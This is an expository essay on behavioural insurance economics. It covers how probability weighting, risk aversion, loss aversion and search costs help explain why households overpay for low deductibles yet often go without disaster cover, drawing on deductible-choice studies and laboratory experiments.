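# Probability weighting, insurance choices and underinsurance against catastrophes

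## Expected loss, risk aversion and probability weighting in insurance

Probability weighting means treating a known probability as if it were larger or smaller than it is when making a choice. The idea comes from psychology, where it helped explain choices between gambles. Economists now use it to study insurance, where households' choices seem inconsistent. Many people pay well above the expected loss to insure against losing a few hundred dollars, while many others have no cover against a flood or an earthquake that could destroy their home.

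Schwarcz's *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation* (2010), a review by a legal scholar, gives many examples of people overinsuring against small losses and underinsuring against catastrophes. When a seller offered households insurance against phone-line repair bills, 57 percent bought it, paying 45 cents a month for cover with an expected value of 26 cents. In a study of deductibles, most buyers paid about four times the expected value of the extra cover to get a lower deductible. Yet many property owners in flood-prone areas did not buy federal flood insurance, even though the government subsidised it heavily and often required it by law.

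### The terms, on one small policy

A house might have a 4 percent chance of $1,000 of damage in a year and a 0.1 percent chance of $200,000, with at most one of these losses occurring. The *expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Here that is $40 plus $200, or $240.

The owner pays an insurer an annual *premium* of $220. The policy has a *deductible* of $500, the part of a loss that the owner pays before the insurer pays anything, and a *coverage limit* of $150,000, the most the insurer will pay on a claim. After the minor damage, the insurer pays $500. After the major damage, it pays $150,000 and the owner pays the other $50,000. The insurer's expected claim payment is therefore $20 plus $150, or $170. The remaining $50 of the premium is the *load*, which goes towards the insurer's costs and profit. Economists call a premium with no load "fair".

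This owner is underinsured because the policy's limit is too low to cover a serious loss. A neighbour with no policy is also underinsured, and the word more often has this second meaning in discussions of floods and earthquakes.

Suppose the same insurer would charge $140 with a $1,000 deductible. The lower deductible then costs an extra $80 a year and buys a 4 percent chance of receiving $500, which is worth $20 on average.

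### Expected utility and what to insure first

The standard account of such choices is expected utility. A person with wealth w who faces a loss L with probability p, and has no insurance, has an expected utility of

p × u(w − L) + (1 − p) × u(w),

where u gives the utility of each level of wealth. With a policy that costs P and pays q after a loss, it becomes

p × u(w − P − L + q) + (1 − p) × u(w − P).

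The course notes *Economics of insurance* call this setup Mossin's model. Risk aversion here means that each extra dollar of wealth adds less to utility, u, than the last. A dollar received after a disaster, when the household is poor, is therefore worth more to it than a dollar of premium it paid when it was comfortable.

How much more depends on the size of the loss. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, use the example of a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000. They assume constant absolute risk aversion, a form of u in which wealth drops out and a single number, r, measures the dislike of risk. *Willingness to pay* for full cover, the highest premium the household would accept, is then the z that solves

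exp(rz) = p × exp(rL) + (1 − p).

A household with constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.0001 would pay up to $824 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $500. For a 5% chance of losing $500, an expected loss of $25, it would pay up to $25.60. If an insurer charges 20% more than the expected claim, the premiums are $600 and $30, so the household buys the first policy and refuses the second. When losses are small relative to 1/r, doubling the loss doubles the expected loss but roughly quadruples the extra that a risk-averse person will pay on top of it. This kind of risk aversion therefore gives people a reason to insure large losses but hardly any reason to insure small ones.

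Jan Mossin's 1968 paper *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing* (reprinted 1992) shows that such a person should buy full cover at a fair premium, but less than full cover when the premium includes a load proportional to the cover. If each dollar of cover costs 6 cents and the chance of a loss is 5 percent, a household with full cover is equally rich whether or not the loss happens, so a dollar is worth the same to it either way. Dropping the last dollar of cover saves 6 cents for certain and gives up a claim worth 5 cents on average, at almost no extra risk. The household therefore keeps reducing its cover until the growing risk outweighs the saving.

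Schlesinger (2006), in *Mossin's Theorem for Upper‐Limit Insurance Policies*, proved Mossin's theorem for policies with a coverage limit. Hong (2019), in *Remarks on the Mossin Theorem*, extended it to any class of contracts that includes full cover, provided that the household's initial wealth is certain. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002) lists a companion result alongside the theorem, that if people grow less averse to a given risk as they get richer, they will also pay less for full cover against it.

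Kenneth Arrow argues in *Optimal Insurance Arrangements* that a household should leave the first part of any loss uncovered. If the premium is the expected claim payment plus a proportional load, the best policy pays nothing up to some amount and all of the loss beyond that amount. This is because a given sum of expected claims helps the household most when it is poorest, which is after the largest losses. A sensible buyer should therefore want a deductible, and should not try to save money with a low coverage limit. Schwarcz adds two practical reasons why a high deductible is a bargain. Owners who pay the first dollars of any loss take more care, and low deductibles tend to attract the customers most likely to claim, which raises the price of low-deductible policies.

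Under expected utility theory, a mildly risk-averse household could reasonably turn down disaster cover if the premium is far above the expected claim payment. But if a subsidy has lowered the premium to the expected claim payment or below, Mossin's result implies that any risk-averse household should buy full cover. The theory also implies that households should insure the house against ruin and pay for small repairs themselves, which is the reverse of what many do.

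### Rabin's calibration argument

Strong risk aversion alone does not explain why people buy low deductibles, for a reason the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. In one of his examples, which Barseghyan and colleagues repeat, a person at any level of wealth would turn down a coin flip in which she could lose $10 or win $10.10. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down a coin flip in which she could lose $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

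The absurdity comes from compounding. Because she refuses the small bet, the next $10.10 must add less utility than the last $10 did. A dollar in the block just above her present wealth is therefore worth, on average, about 1 percent less than a dollar in the block just below. She would refuse at every level of wealth, so the same drop recurs from each block to the next. Measured in dollars of the block just below her present wealth, even an endless series of blocks above it is worth no more than about $1,010. Each block further down is worth 1 percent more than the one above it, so the hundred blocks that make up a $1,000 loss are worth about $1,700, and no prize can make up for losing them.

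The same problem arises with insurance. Suppose a household's only risk is a 4 percent chance of losing $500, and it pays $80 to insure against it. Under constant absolute risk aversion, its r must be at least 0.0053, more than fifty times the 0.0001 used above. A household with that r would refuse every coin flip that could lose it more than about $131, even if winning paid a million dollars, and nobody behaves like this. Even an r of 0.0001 is implausible at higher stakes, because it implies that the household would pay more than $31,000 to remove a 0.1 percent chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $100.

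One defence of expected utility is that people face a lifetime of connected decisions, and that treating each one as a single bet on total wealth is only a simplification, as Barseghyan and colleagues point out. A horse race is over in minutes while a home insurance policy runs for a year, so the same utility function need not apply to both. This weakens the argument against expected utility, but an economist who allows a new utility function for each kind of decision can predict very little from one kind to the next. Dropping expected utility does not by itself remove the difficulty either, since *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that similar arguments apply to many of its rivals. Something other than the curvature of u has to explain much of people's aversion to small losses, or the theory will imply an absurd fear of moderate ones.

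### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which two psychologists published in 1979 and revised in Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), offers a candidate. It departs from expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, such as their present position, instead of total wealth, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. And people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a single possible loss, the weight in the 1992 version is

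w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

with g equal to 0.69 for losses. If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With g below 1, the function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

For a loss with a probability of 1 percent, the numerator of the weighting function is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417. The bracket in the denominator is 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing gives a weight of 0.040, so a person treats a 1 percent risk as a 4 percent risk. For a probability of 0.01 percent, the numerator is 0.00174 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is about 0.17 percent, some 17 times the actual probability.

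| True probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |

Among small probabilities, the ratio of weight to probability roughly doubles with each tenfold drop in probability, without limit. At one in a million, the weight is about 72 times the probability. Where several losses are possible, the 1992 theory weights them cumulatively, starting from the worst. In the sample policy, the 0.1 percent chance of losing $200,000 gets a weight of 0.84 percent, more than eight times its probability. The weight on the 4 percent chance of losing $1,000 is the increase in the weighting function from 0.1 to 4.1 percent, which is about 9 percent, or a little over twice its probability.

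Weights of this sort reduce the risk aversion needed to explain insurance purchases. In their example of a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000, Barseghyan and colleagues suppose that households treat the chance as 10 percent. A household willing to pay $1,500 for full cover would need an r of about 0.00022 under expected utility, but only 0.00009 with the inflated weight. Barseghyan and colleagues call the gap between 5 and 10 percent a *probability distortion*. The term is deliberately neutral about the cause, because a household that knows the risk but overweights it makes the same purchase as one that mistakenly believes the risk is higher.

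The probability weighting function only partly explains how people value insurance against small losses. If people value money linearly, the function implies that cover against a 4 percent chance of losing $500 is worth about $48, which is far more than the expected loss of $20 but still well short of $80.

The evidence for the function is also limited, particularly for rare events. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices. For losses with a probability of 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the students' choices were risk averse, which favours insurance. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was $4. But 1 percent was the lowest probability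 in the experiment, so the weight for one chance in ten thousand is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman described the fit as reasonably good only between 5 and 95 percent.

Other formulas give very different results for smaller probabilities. One that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, with the parameter that Barseghyan and colleagues use to plot it, turns 5 percent into 13 percent, close to the 11 percent in the table. But it turns 0.01 percent into about 1.4 percent, which is about 145 times the actual probability rather than 17 times. Barseghyan and colleagues doubt that there is much evidence for such a steep curve near zero. The 1979 version of prospect theory instead had a break there, to allow for people who ignore an event once its probability is small enough. Later theorists seem to have adopted the steep curves to remove the break. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that people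 may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, and a smooth curve with g at 0.69 can represent only the overweighting.

Taken literally, then, the function inflates the probabilities of the rarest disasters most. A household with a 0.01 percent chance of losing a $200,000 house has an expected loss of $20 a year, but with the inflated weight it should treat that risk like an expected loss of $347. In the full theory, the pain of a loss grows a little more slowly than its size, which makes insuring large losses less attractive. Even so, the household should be willing to pay about $146, seven times the expected loss, and so should be eager to buy flood or earthquake cover even at a heavy load. Probability weighting therefore makes it harder to explain why people leave their homes without disaster insurance, although it helps to explain why they pay so much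 for low deductibles.

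## What deductible choices show about probability weighting

Deductible choices let economists test probability weighting on ordinary households spending their own money. Insurers record every combination of deductible and premium that each customer could choose, and the claims that followed. A lower deductible covers only the first few hundred dollars of a loss, so its value hardly depends on how bad the loss might be.

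### Sydnor's home insurance customers

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied a random sample of about 50,000 customers of a large home insurer, all in one state and one year. They could choose among four deductibles. Only 17 percent had the $1,000 deductible, while 48 percent had $500, 35 percent had $250 and fewer than 1 percent had $100. Schilbach's *Lectures 7 and 8* (2020), notes for a course at MIT, reproduce Sydnor's main tables.

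Customers with the $500 deductible paid on average $99.85 a year more than they would have paid with a $1,000 deductible. They made claims at a rate of 4.3 percent a year, so the extra cover was worth at most $21.50 a year to them on average. Customers with the $250 deductible paid $73.79 more than they would have paid with a $500 deductible. Their claim rate was 4.9 percent, so the extra cover was worth at most $12.25. One of them, whose house was built in 1966 and insured for $181,700, paid $661 but could have had a $1,000 deductible for $504.

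Some customers had probably not thought about their deductible for years. When lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 cost $50, about nine in ten customers had a deductible below $1,000, whether they were new or had been with the company for more than a decade. When it cost $100, the share fell to 67 percent among customers who had been with the company for less than three years but hardly changed among long-standing customers.

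Sydnor therefore worked out the implied risk aversion only for the 6,268 customers who had joined that year, of whom 3,791 chose the $500 or $250 deductible. He measured it with the coefficient of relative risk aversion (r multiplied by wealth), which economists often assume lies between 0 and 2, based on how people behave when the stakes are large. If each customer had $1 million, the median buyer's choice implied a coefficient of at least 1,839 for the $500 deductible and at least 4,337 for the $250 deductible. With wealth of $50,000, the figures were still 98 and 226. Even with wealth of only $5,000, the implied risk aversion would make 93 percent of these buyers refuse every coin flip that could lose them $1,000, whatever the prize, so Rabin's argument applies to real customers as well as hypothetical gamblers.

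Schilbach summarises the other explanations that Sydnor considered:

- **Shortage of cash.** This is unlikely among people with fairly expensive homes.
- **Sales pressure.** The company was not a cheap one, so its agents often suggested high deductibles to bring the premium down.
- **Avoiding extremes.** Customers may prefer the middle of a menu, but that does not explain why so many chose $250 over $500.
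- **Overestimating the risk.** Customers would have to be badly wrong, including many who had been with the company for over 15 years.
- **Loss aversion.** Sydnor preferred this explanation.

The case against two of these explanations is weaker than it looks, because it depends on long-standing customers. Only 6 percent of new customers chose the $250 deductible, so a preference for the middle of the menu could account for many of the active choices. Fifteen years is also a short time to learn about a 4 percent risk. A household with a 4.2 percent chance of a claim each year has a 53 percent chance of going 15 years without one. With a 10 percent risk, the chance would still be 21 percent, so a customer who wrongly believed her risk was that high might see little reason to change her mind after 15 years without a claim.

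### Separating risk aversion from distortion

*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) estimates risk aversion and probability distortion together. It uses the initial deductible choices of 4,170 households that first bought both car and home insurance from one large American company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose three deductibles, one each for collision, comprehensive and home cover. Collision cover pays for damage to the car in a crash, and comprehensive cover pays for other damage to it, such as theft or broken glass. The home policy covers most causes of damage but specifically excludes some, such as floods and earthquakes.

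The economists estimated each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records for car insurance and more than a million for home insurance. They predicted the number of claims from the household's characteristics, then adjusted that prediction for the household's own claims history.

| | Collision | Comprehensive | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a claim in a year | 6.9% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
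| Average price of going from $1,000 to $500 | $41 | $23 | $74 |
| Expected value at the average chance | $34.50 | $10.50 | $42 |
| Average price of going from $500 to $250 | $54 | $30 | $56 |
| Expected value at the average chance | $17.25 | $5.25 | $21 |
| Households with a deductible below $500 | 26% | 53% | 31% |

Low deductibles were the worst value on comprehensive cover, where lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 cost nearly six times its expected value. Yet it was the only one of the three types of cover on which most households chose a deductible below $500. Overweighting small probabilities would produce this pattern, but households may also have been less careful about a choice that cost only $30.

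The economists' model replaces the probability of a claim with a weight, W. With wealth w, premium P and deductible D, the household values a policy at

W × u(w − P − D) + (1 − W) × u(w − P).

If the weight W equals the true probability, the model reduces to expected utility. Either a high W or a strongly curved utility function u can make someone pay too much for a low deductible, so a single choice between two deductibles cannot separate their effects.

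A third deductible makes it possible to distinguish probability weighting from risk aversion. Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a claim, pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. It may have no risk aversion but treat 5 percent as 10 percent, which makes $500 of cover worth $50 to it. Or it could weight 5 percent correctly and be risk averse, with an r of 0.00222. The two explanations imply different values for lowering the deductible again, from $500 to $250. The household that overweights would pay another $25, because it multiplies every dollar of cover by the same 10 percent. The risk-averse household would pay only $18.61, because an extra dollar of cover is worth less to it when it has less to lose.

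Nobody observes these maximum prices directly, so Barseghyan and colleagues inferred them from how deductible choices changed with the premium among households with the same chance of a claim. This works only if some differences in premiums are unrelated to households' attitudes to risk, which is plausible for differences due to location or discounts. Comparing households with different chances of a claim then shows how the weight changes with the probability.

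### The estimated weights

Households treated a 2 percent chance of a claim as 8.3 percent, a 5 percent chance as 11.1 percent and a 10 percent chance as 15.6 percent. They behaved roughly as if they added six percentage points to each probability. The table compares these estimates with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function and with two rival theories, each fitted to match the estimate at 2 percent.

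| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | 1992 function | Loss aversion | Disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.0% | 39% | 33% |

The loss aversion in the table comes from a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. The older version, which measures losses from present wealth, cannot explain deductible choices, because paying a premium and paying a deductible both count as losses. Kőszegi and Rabin instead measure gains and losses from what a person expected. Someone who probably will not have a claim feels a claim as a loss, and the theory gives it a weight of

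m + L(1 − m)m,

where m is the true probability and L is the strength of loss aversion. To turn 2 percent into 8.3 percent, L must be about 3.2. But the added weight is then almost proportional to the probability when m is small, so the theory turns 10 percent into 39 percent, far above the estimate of 15.6 percent.

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which people suffer extra when an outcome is worse than the sure amount they would have accepted in place of the gamble, fails in the same way. The weight is m(1 + b)/(1 + bm), where b is the strength of the aversion, and it also rises much too steeply. Sydnor's preferred explanation therefore cannot by itself explain these choices. Loss aversion could still play a part alongside probability weighting, since Barseghyan and colleagues could not measure the two separately.

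Adding probability distortion to the model also lowers the best estimate of risk aversion, r, from 0.0129 to 0.00064, about a twentieth as much. For a household with a 5 percent chance of a claim and a premium of $200, lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $25 on average. The lower estimate of risk aversion alone would raise the household's willingness to pay for this to about $35, distortion alone would raise it to about $56, and the two together would raise it to about $75.

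Expected utility with the larger r also predicts a willingness to pay of about $75 at a 5 percent chance of a claim, so the evidence for distortion has to come from households with higher or lower chances. Under expected utility, willingness to pay rises from $34 at a 2 percent chance to $154 at 12.5 percent. With distortion, it rises only from $57 to $114, which fits the actual choices better.

Rabin's argument still partly applies to the lower r. If r stayed constant at 0.00064, a household would refuse any coin flip that could lose it more than about $1,100. But the estimate of r depends heavily on the assumed form of u. When the economists assumed constant relative risk aversion instead, r fell to about 0.00001 at average wealth and the distortions became somewhat larger.

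In a 2016 study, which Barseghyan and colleagues describe in their 2018 review, three of the same economists dropped the assumption that households share a common pattern of preferences. Each household could have its own risk aversion and its own weights, as long as these stayed the same across its three choices. Distortion with no risk aversion could explain the choices of between 70 and 80 percent of households, while risk aversion with no distortion could explain those of fewer than 40 percent. The economists estimated that the average weight was at least 7 percent for a 2 percent chance and at least 12 percent for a 5 percent chance. They left out the 13 percent of households whose choices fit no reasonable version of the model.

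Households also differed a great deal. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for unobserved differences between households, the middle half had weights between about 0.55 and 1.25 times the average. Households near the bottom of the distribution had a quarter of the average weight. At a 5 percent chance of a claim, that is a weight of about 3 percent, so a few households seem to underweight the risk. Adding the estimated random error to simulations of the original model also changed about half of the choices.

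### Mistaken beliefs, defaults and overlooked options

These distortions could come from either overweighting or mistaken beliefs. Barseghyan and colleagues could not tell which, because the company's records show households' claims but not their beliefs. The distinction matters for policy because telling households how rarely people claim might help those with mistaken beliefs but would do little for those who already know the odds.

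Both readings assume that households compare every deductible on the menu. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019) dropped this assumption in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*. In their main model, each deductible has some chance of being considered. The household then chooses the one with the highest expected utility among those it considers, without distorting probabilities. This model closely matched households' choices of collision, comprehensive and home deductibles. In the estimates, households were strongly risk averse on average but less likely to consider low deductibles than high ones.

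Limited consideration weakens the inference from a third deductible. Suppose the household in the earlier example pays $50 for a $500 deductible but does not pay another $20 for a $250 one. This choice favours risk aversion over distortion if the household compared all three deductibles, because a household that treated 5 percent as 10 percent would have paid up to $25. If it never considered the $250 deductible, the choice does not favour either explanation. But a model that allows for overlooked options and rules out distortion needs strong risk aversion to explain the low deductibles people do buy, which brings back Rabin's problem.

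Other evidence also suggests that households do not consider every combination of deductibles. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) reports that virtually no household in its sample of car insurance customers had a higher deductible for comprehensive than for collision cover. Under expected utility, some households would choose that combination if low deductibles are worse value on comprehensive cover, as in the averages above. Households may avoid it because they overweight the rarer risk, or they may never think of it.

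Defaults may also have some effect. *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* reports an experiment in which participants chose twice between a low-deductible and a high-deductible health plan. The risk stayed the same, but the researchers switched the default between rounds. In the second round, 58 percent chose the same plan again, so at most 42 percent can have followed the default both times. Even when the low deductible was the best choice for them, only slightly more than half of participants chose it. This is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for low deductibles, though homeowners may choose differently from people picking a health plan in an experiment.

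### Other evidence on insurance buyers

Car insurance customers in Israel were much less likely to choose low deductibles. In Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2007 study, which Barseghyan and colleagues review, only about 18 percent chose the lowest of four deductibles. Cohen and Einav assumed expected utility and let risk aversion vary between people. The median customer had an r of 0.0000073, which is close to indifference to risks of this size, but the mean was 0.0019 because a minority appeared extremely risk averse. An average probability weight can therefore hide a large group of people who do not overpay at all.

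If probability weighting is a stable trait, measuring people's attitudes to risk should help predict what insurance they buy. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor tested this with 1,730 subjects and found that measured risk attitudes predicted insurance choices poorly. The weights that economists infer from deductibles may therefore reflect how people shop for insurance more than how they treat probabilities in general.

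Jung and Jung (2025), in *Economics of Property Insurance*, examined home insurance contracts for millions of American households, far more than the earlier data covered. They estimated households' risk aversion and the cost of moral hazard, which arises when insured people take less care. Neither estimate measures how households weight probabilities.

### Rarer losses

The estimates from deductibles cover only fairly common losses. Most of the claim probabilities that Barseghyan and colleagues observed were between zero and 16 percent, and few were below 1 percent. As the probability approaches zero, the weight on their fitted curve approaches about 6.7 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that a household with a 0.01 percent chance of losing a $200,000 house would pay more than $13,000 a year to insure it, even without any risk aversion. The curve reasonably summarizes how people treat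 a 5 percent risk of paying a deductible, but it cannot show how they treat the risk of a disaster.

The telephone-wire insurance mentioned earlier covered a rarer loss, with a chance of about 0.5 percent a month. Charles Cicchetti and Jeffrey Dubin analysed the purchases in 1994 and found almost no sign of overweighting. But Barseghyan and colleagues caution against relying on this result, because the price, repair cost and probability barely varied between customers. In Cicchetti and Dubin's model, many purchases were also explained by a liking for insurance itself, and the estimates implied that 37 percent of households enjoyed risk and another 22 percent preferred less money to more.

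## Why some people ignore rare losses and others overpay to insure them

Kahneman and Tversky remarked in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, but smooth weighting functions allow only for the overweighting. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that such functions imply people will buy full cover against any loss that is rare enough, even if buying the policy has a fixed cost. Experiments can test this prediction at probabilities far below those in the deductible data.

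### Insuring probable small losses

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked subjects to imagine drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000 red and blue balls. They would lose points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance. One urn held a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250 blue balls with a loss of 4 points each. The expected loss and the premium were both one point for every urn. Subjects bought more insurance against the probable small losses than against the rare large ones.

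Slovic and his co-authors suggested two explanations, both contrary to expected utility. Subjects may have ignored any loss whose probability fell below some threshold, or each extra point lost may have hurt less than the one before. In the second case, a certain loss of one point would seem worse than a small chance of losing 1,000.

The 1992 version of prospect theory includes this second effect by making the pain of a loss proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. But combined with the weighting function, this implies that people would pay up to 4.4 points to insure against the rarest loss and only about 1 point to insure against the most likely one, the reverse of what Slovic and his co-authors found.

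Later experiments gave conflicting results, which Theil reviews in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000). Hershey and Schoemaker used money instead of points, and their subjects preferred to insure the rare large losses. Loubergé and Outreville's subjects did the same when asked one question at a time, but most showed no clear preference when given the questions as a group. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, described as the average number of losses per thousand. He multiplied the 1977 losses by 100 and stated them in money.

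| Chance of loss | Loss in 1977 (points) | Most a person would pay under the 1992 theory (points) | Share of Theil's students who chose insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.4 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 3.0 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.6 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.7 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.3 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 1.0 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 pattern came from the unusual format of urns and points. That is plausible, but the studies he compared also took place at different universities and probably used different instructions. His own students' choices went in the direction the 1992 theory predicts but did not fully match it. According to the theory, cover against the rarest loss was worth more than four times its price, yet 40 percent of the students turned it down.

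### Bids that split in two

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had subjects bid for insurance because a choice to buy or refuse at a set price does not reveal how much a person would have paid. Subjects bid with real money at stake and had several rounds to gain experience. In the first experiment, the loss was always $4 and its probability ranged from 1 to 90 percent, so the expected loss ranged from 4 cents to $3.60. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1 percent. Bids at 1 percent were bimodal, with some subjects bidding nothing and others bidding much more than 4 cents.

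When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, still with a probability of 1 percent, the bids split in a similar way and stayed split over 50 rounds. This suggests that the earlier split didn't arise just because 4 cents was too little to think about. The subjects may have had little to learn from experience, though. At 1 percent a round, there is a 60 percent chance of no loss in 50 rounds. And because the expected loss was 40 cents a round, someone who never insured would on average do no worse than someone who paid 40 cents every time.

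An average can badly misrepresent a group like this. Suppose 60 of 100 people bid nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $40, and the other 40 bid $1 each. The average bid is 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, so the group appears to treat the probability correctly, although nobody in it does. If the 40 bid $4 each instead, the average is $1.60. A person who treated 1 percent as 4 percent, as the 1992 weighting function does, would bid that amount, but nobody in the group bids close to it.

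The difference matters for anyone setting a price. If all 100 people would pay at most $1.60, all would buy at $1 and none at $2. In the split group, 40 people would buy at either price, and cutting the premium to 10 cents would attract nobody else.

This makes survey averages hard to interpret. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks*, by Mankaï, Marchand and Le, combined the results of many studies that asked people what they would pay to insure against unlikely but serious losses. On average, people would pay 87 percent of the expected loss. That could mean most people slightly undervalue such cover, or that many refuse it altogether while a minority would pay several times the expected loss.

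### Worry and perceived probability

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same split in an experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities. Many subjects would pay nothing for insurance, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. Both groups appeared whether the experimenters gave an exact probability or left it ambiguous, but when it was ambiguous, fewer subjects offered nothing and the rest offered more.

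In the ambiguous condition, subjects' offers depended far more on how much they worried about the loss than on how likely they thought it was. Raising the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay. Under the 1992 function, the same increase in a very small probability raises its weight more than a hundredfold. The lack of response is striking, even though subjects with only vague information may not have believed that the risk was a thousand times higher.

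*Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) examined which people ignored a risk and which paid far too much to insure against it. Their choice depended on how concerned they were and was unrelated to their judgments of the probability.

These findings suggest that whether people ignore a rare loss or overpay to insure it depends more on their feelings about the loss than on their estimates of its likelihood. But the link with worry is only a correlation. People who value insurance highly for another reason may also report more worry, so the experiments do not establish that making people worry would make them pay for it.

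### The threshold rule

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, long argued that many people ignore a risk altogether when they think its probability is below some threshold. A homeowner with a threshold of 1 in 500 would not consider insurance against a 1-in-1,000 earthquake at any price, but might pay a great deal to insure against a burst pipe. If people have different thresholds and overweight the small probabilities above them, some will bid nothing to insure against a risk while others bid a great deal.

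In the 2002 study, the people who ignored the risk did not judge it to be less likely than the people who overpaid did, which is a problem for the rule. If people were using a threshold, it cannot have been the same perceived probability for everyone. People may differ in how likely a loss must seem before it concerns them, which fits the evidence but makes the rule harder to test. If an economist infers each person's threshold from whether she buys insurance, the threshold only describes her choice and does not explain it.

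### When finding out has a cost

In *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), Kunreuther and Mark Pauly suggest that a person who maximises expected utility might behave as if she had a threshold because finding out the true probability of a rare event may not be worth the time and effort.

Kunreuther and Pauly's 2001 draft, *Ignoring Disaster*, sets out a model of this kind. A household knows how much it could lose and that insurance exists, but not the probability or the premium. It can ignore insurance, buy from the first insurer it finds, or pay a search cost S to learn both numbers before deciding. If it searches and then buys I dollars of cover at a premium of z per dollar, its expected utility is

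p × u(W − S − L + I − zI) + (1 − p) × u(W − S − zI),

where W is its wealth, L is the loss and p is the probability. The household does not know p or z in advance, so it averages this expression over the values it thinks it might find, choosing the best amount of cover for each. It searches only if the result beats both ignoring insurance and buying at once.

Suppose a household has $500,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $100. Its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, which is a mild form of risk aversion. Without insurance, its expected utility is

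0.001 × ln(400,000) + 0.999 × ln(500,000),

which is the same as having about $499,888 for certain. The household would therefore pay up to $112 for full cover. A subsidised premium of $80 would leave it about $32 better off each year. But if finding out about the policy costs $50 in time and trouble, searching is not worthwhile for a single year's cover, even though the policy is a bargain.

Few homeowners move every year, though. A household that has found the policy can renew it without searching again, and after two years it has gained about $63, more than the $50 search cost. A one-off search cost therefore cannot explain why someone would ignore subsidised insurance for decades.

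Pessimism about prices can lengthen the delay. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that many people expect insurers to overcharge them, and that a persistent sales agent makes them more suspicious. If the household sees a one-in-five chance of finding the $80 policy and expects any other policy to be too expensive, the expected gain from searching falls to about $6 a year, and it would take eight years to justify the cost of searching.

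Search costs explain much more when the premium includes a load. If cover costs 10 percent more than the expected claim, the best policy for this household insures only about $54,500 of the loss and leaves the household about $4 a year better off. It would then take nearly 13 years to recover the cost of searching. With a load of 30 percent, the household should buy no cover.

The model explains laboratory results less well. Schade and his co-authors gave some subjects an exact probability, so those subjects had nothing to search for, yet many of them still offered nothing for insurance. Kunreuther and Pauly also count attention and worry as burdens, which might apply even when people are given the numbers, but if nobody measures the effort of paying attention, it can be used to explain almost any refusal.

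Some people may not look for the probability of a loss because they do not see how they would use it. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber in which only 22 percent of subjects asked for probabilities when they evaluated risky business decisions. In another experiment, people did not distinguish between a 1-in-100,000 risk and a 1-in-10-million risk when they judged how safe it was to live near a chemical plant. A household that reacts the same way to both probabilities has little reason to find out which is correct.

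### An experiment in which people insured the rarer losses

In 2009 the economists Laury, McInnes and Swarthout reported that their subjects insured rare losses more often than common ones. The economists wanted subjects to feel that they were risking their own money, so they first had them earn $60 by answering at least 8 of 15 quiz questions correctly. All but one subject did.

Each subject then made 18 decisions about whether to insure against losing money in a draw from a basket of orange and white balls. Drawing an orange ball would cost the subject some or all of the $60. Subjects saw how many balls of each colour the basket held, how much they could lose and what full cover would cost. After the last decision, the experimenters picked one of the 18 at random and played it for real, so any decision could affect how much money the subject kept.

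The economists compared gambles with the same expected loss and the same load. A 1 percent chance of losing $60, for instance, has the same expected loss as a 10 percent chance of losing $6. Subjects bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. Ordinary risk aversion would also favour insuring the larger loss, but only slightly for sums this small, so overweighting is a natural explanation.

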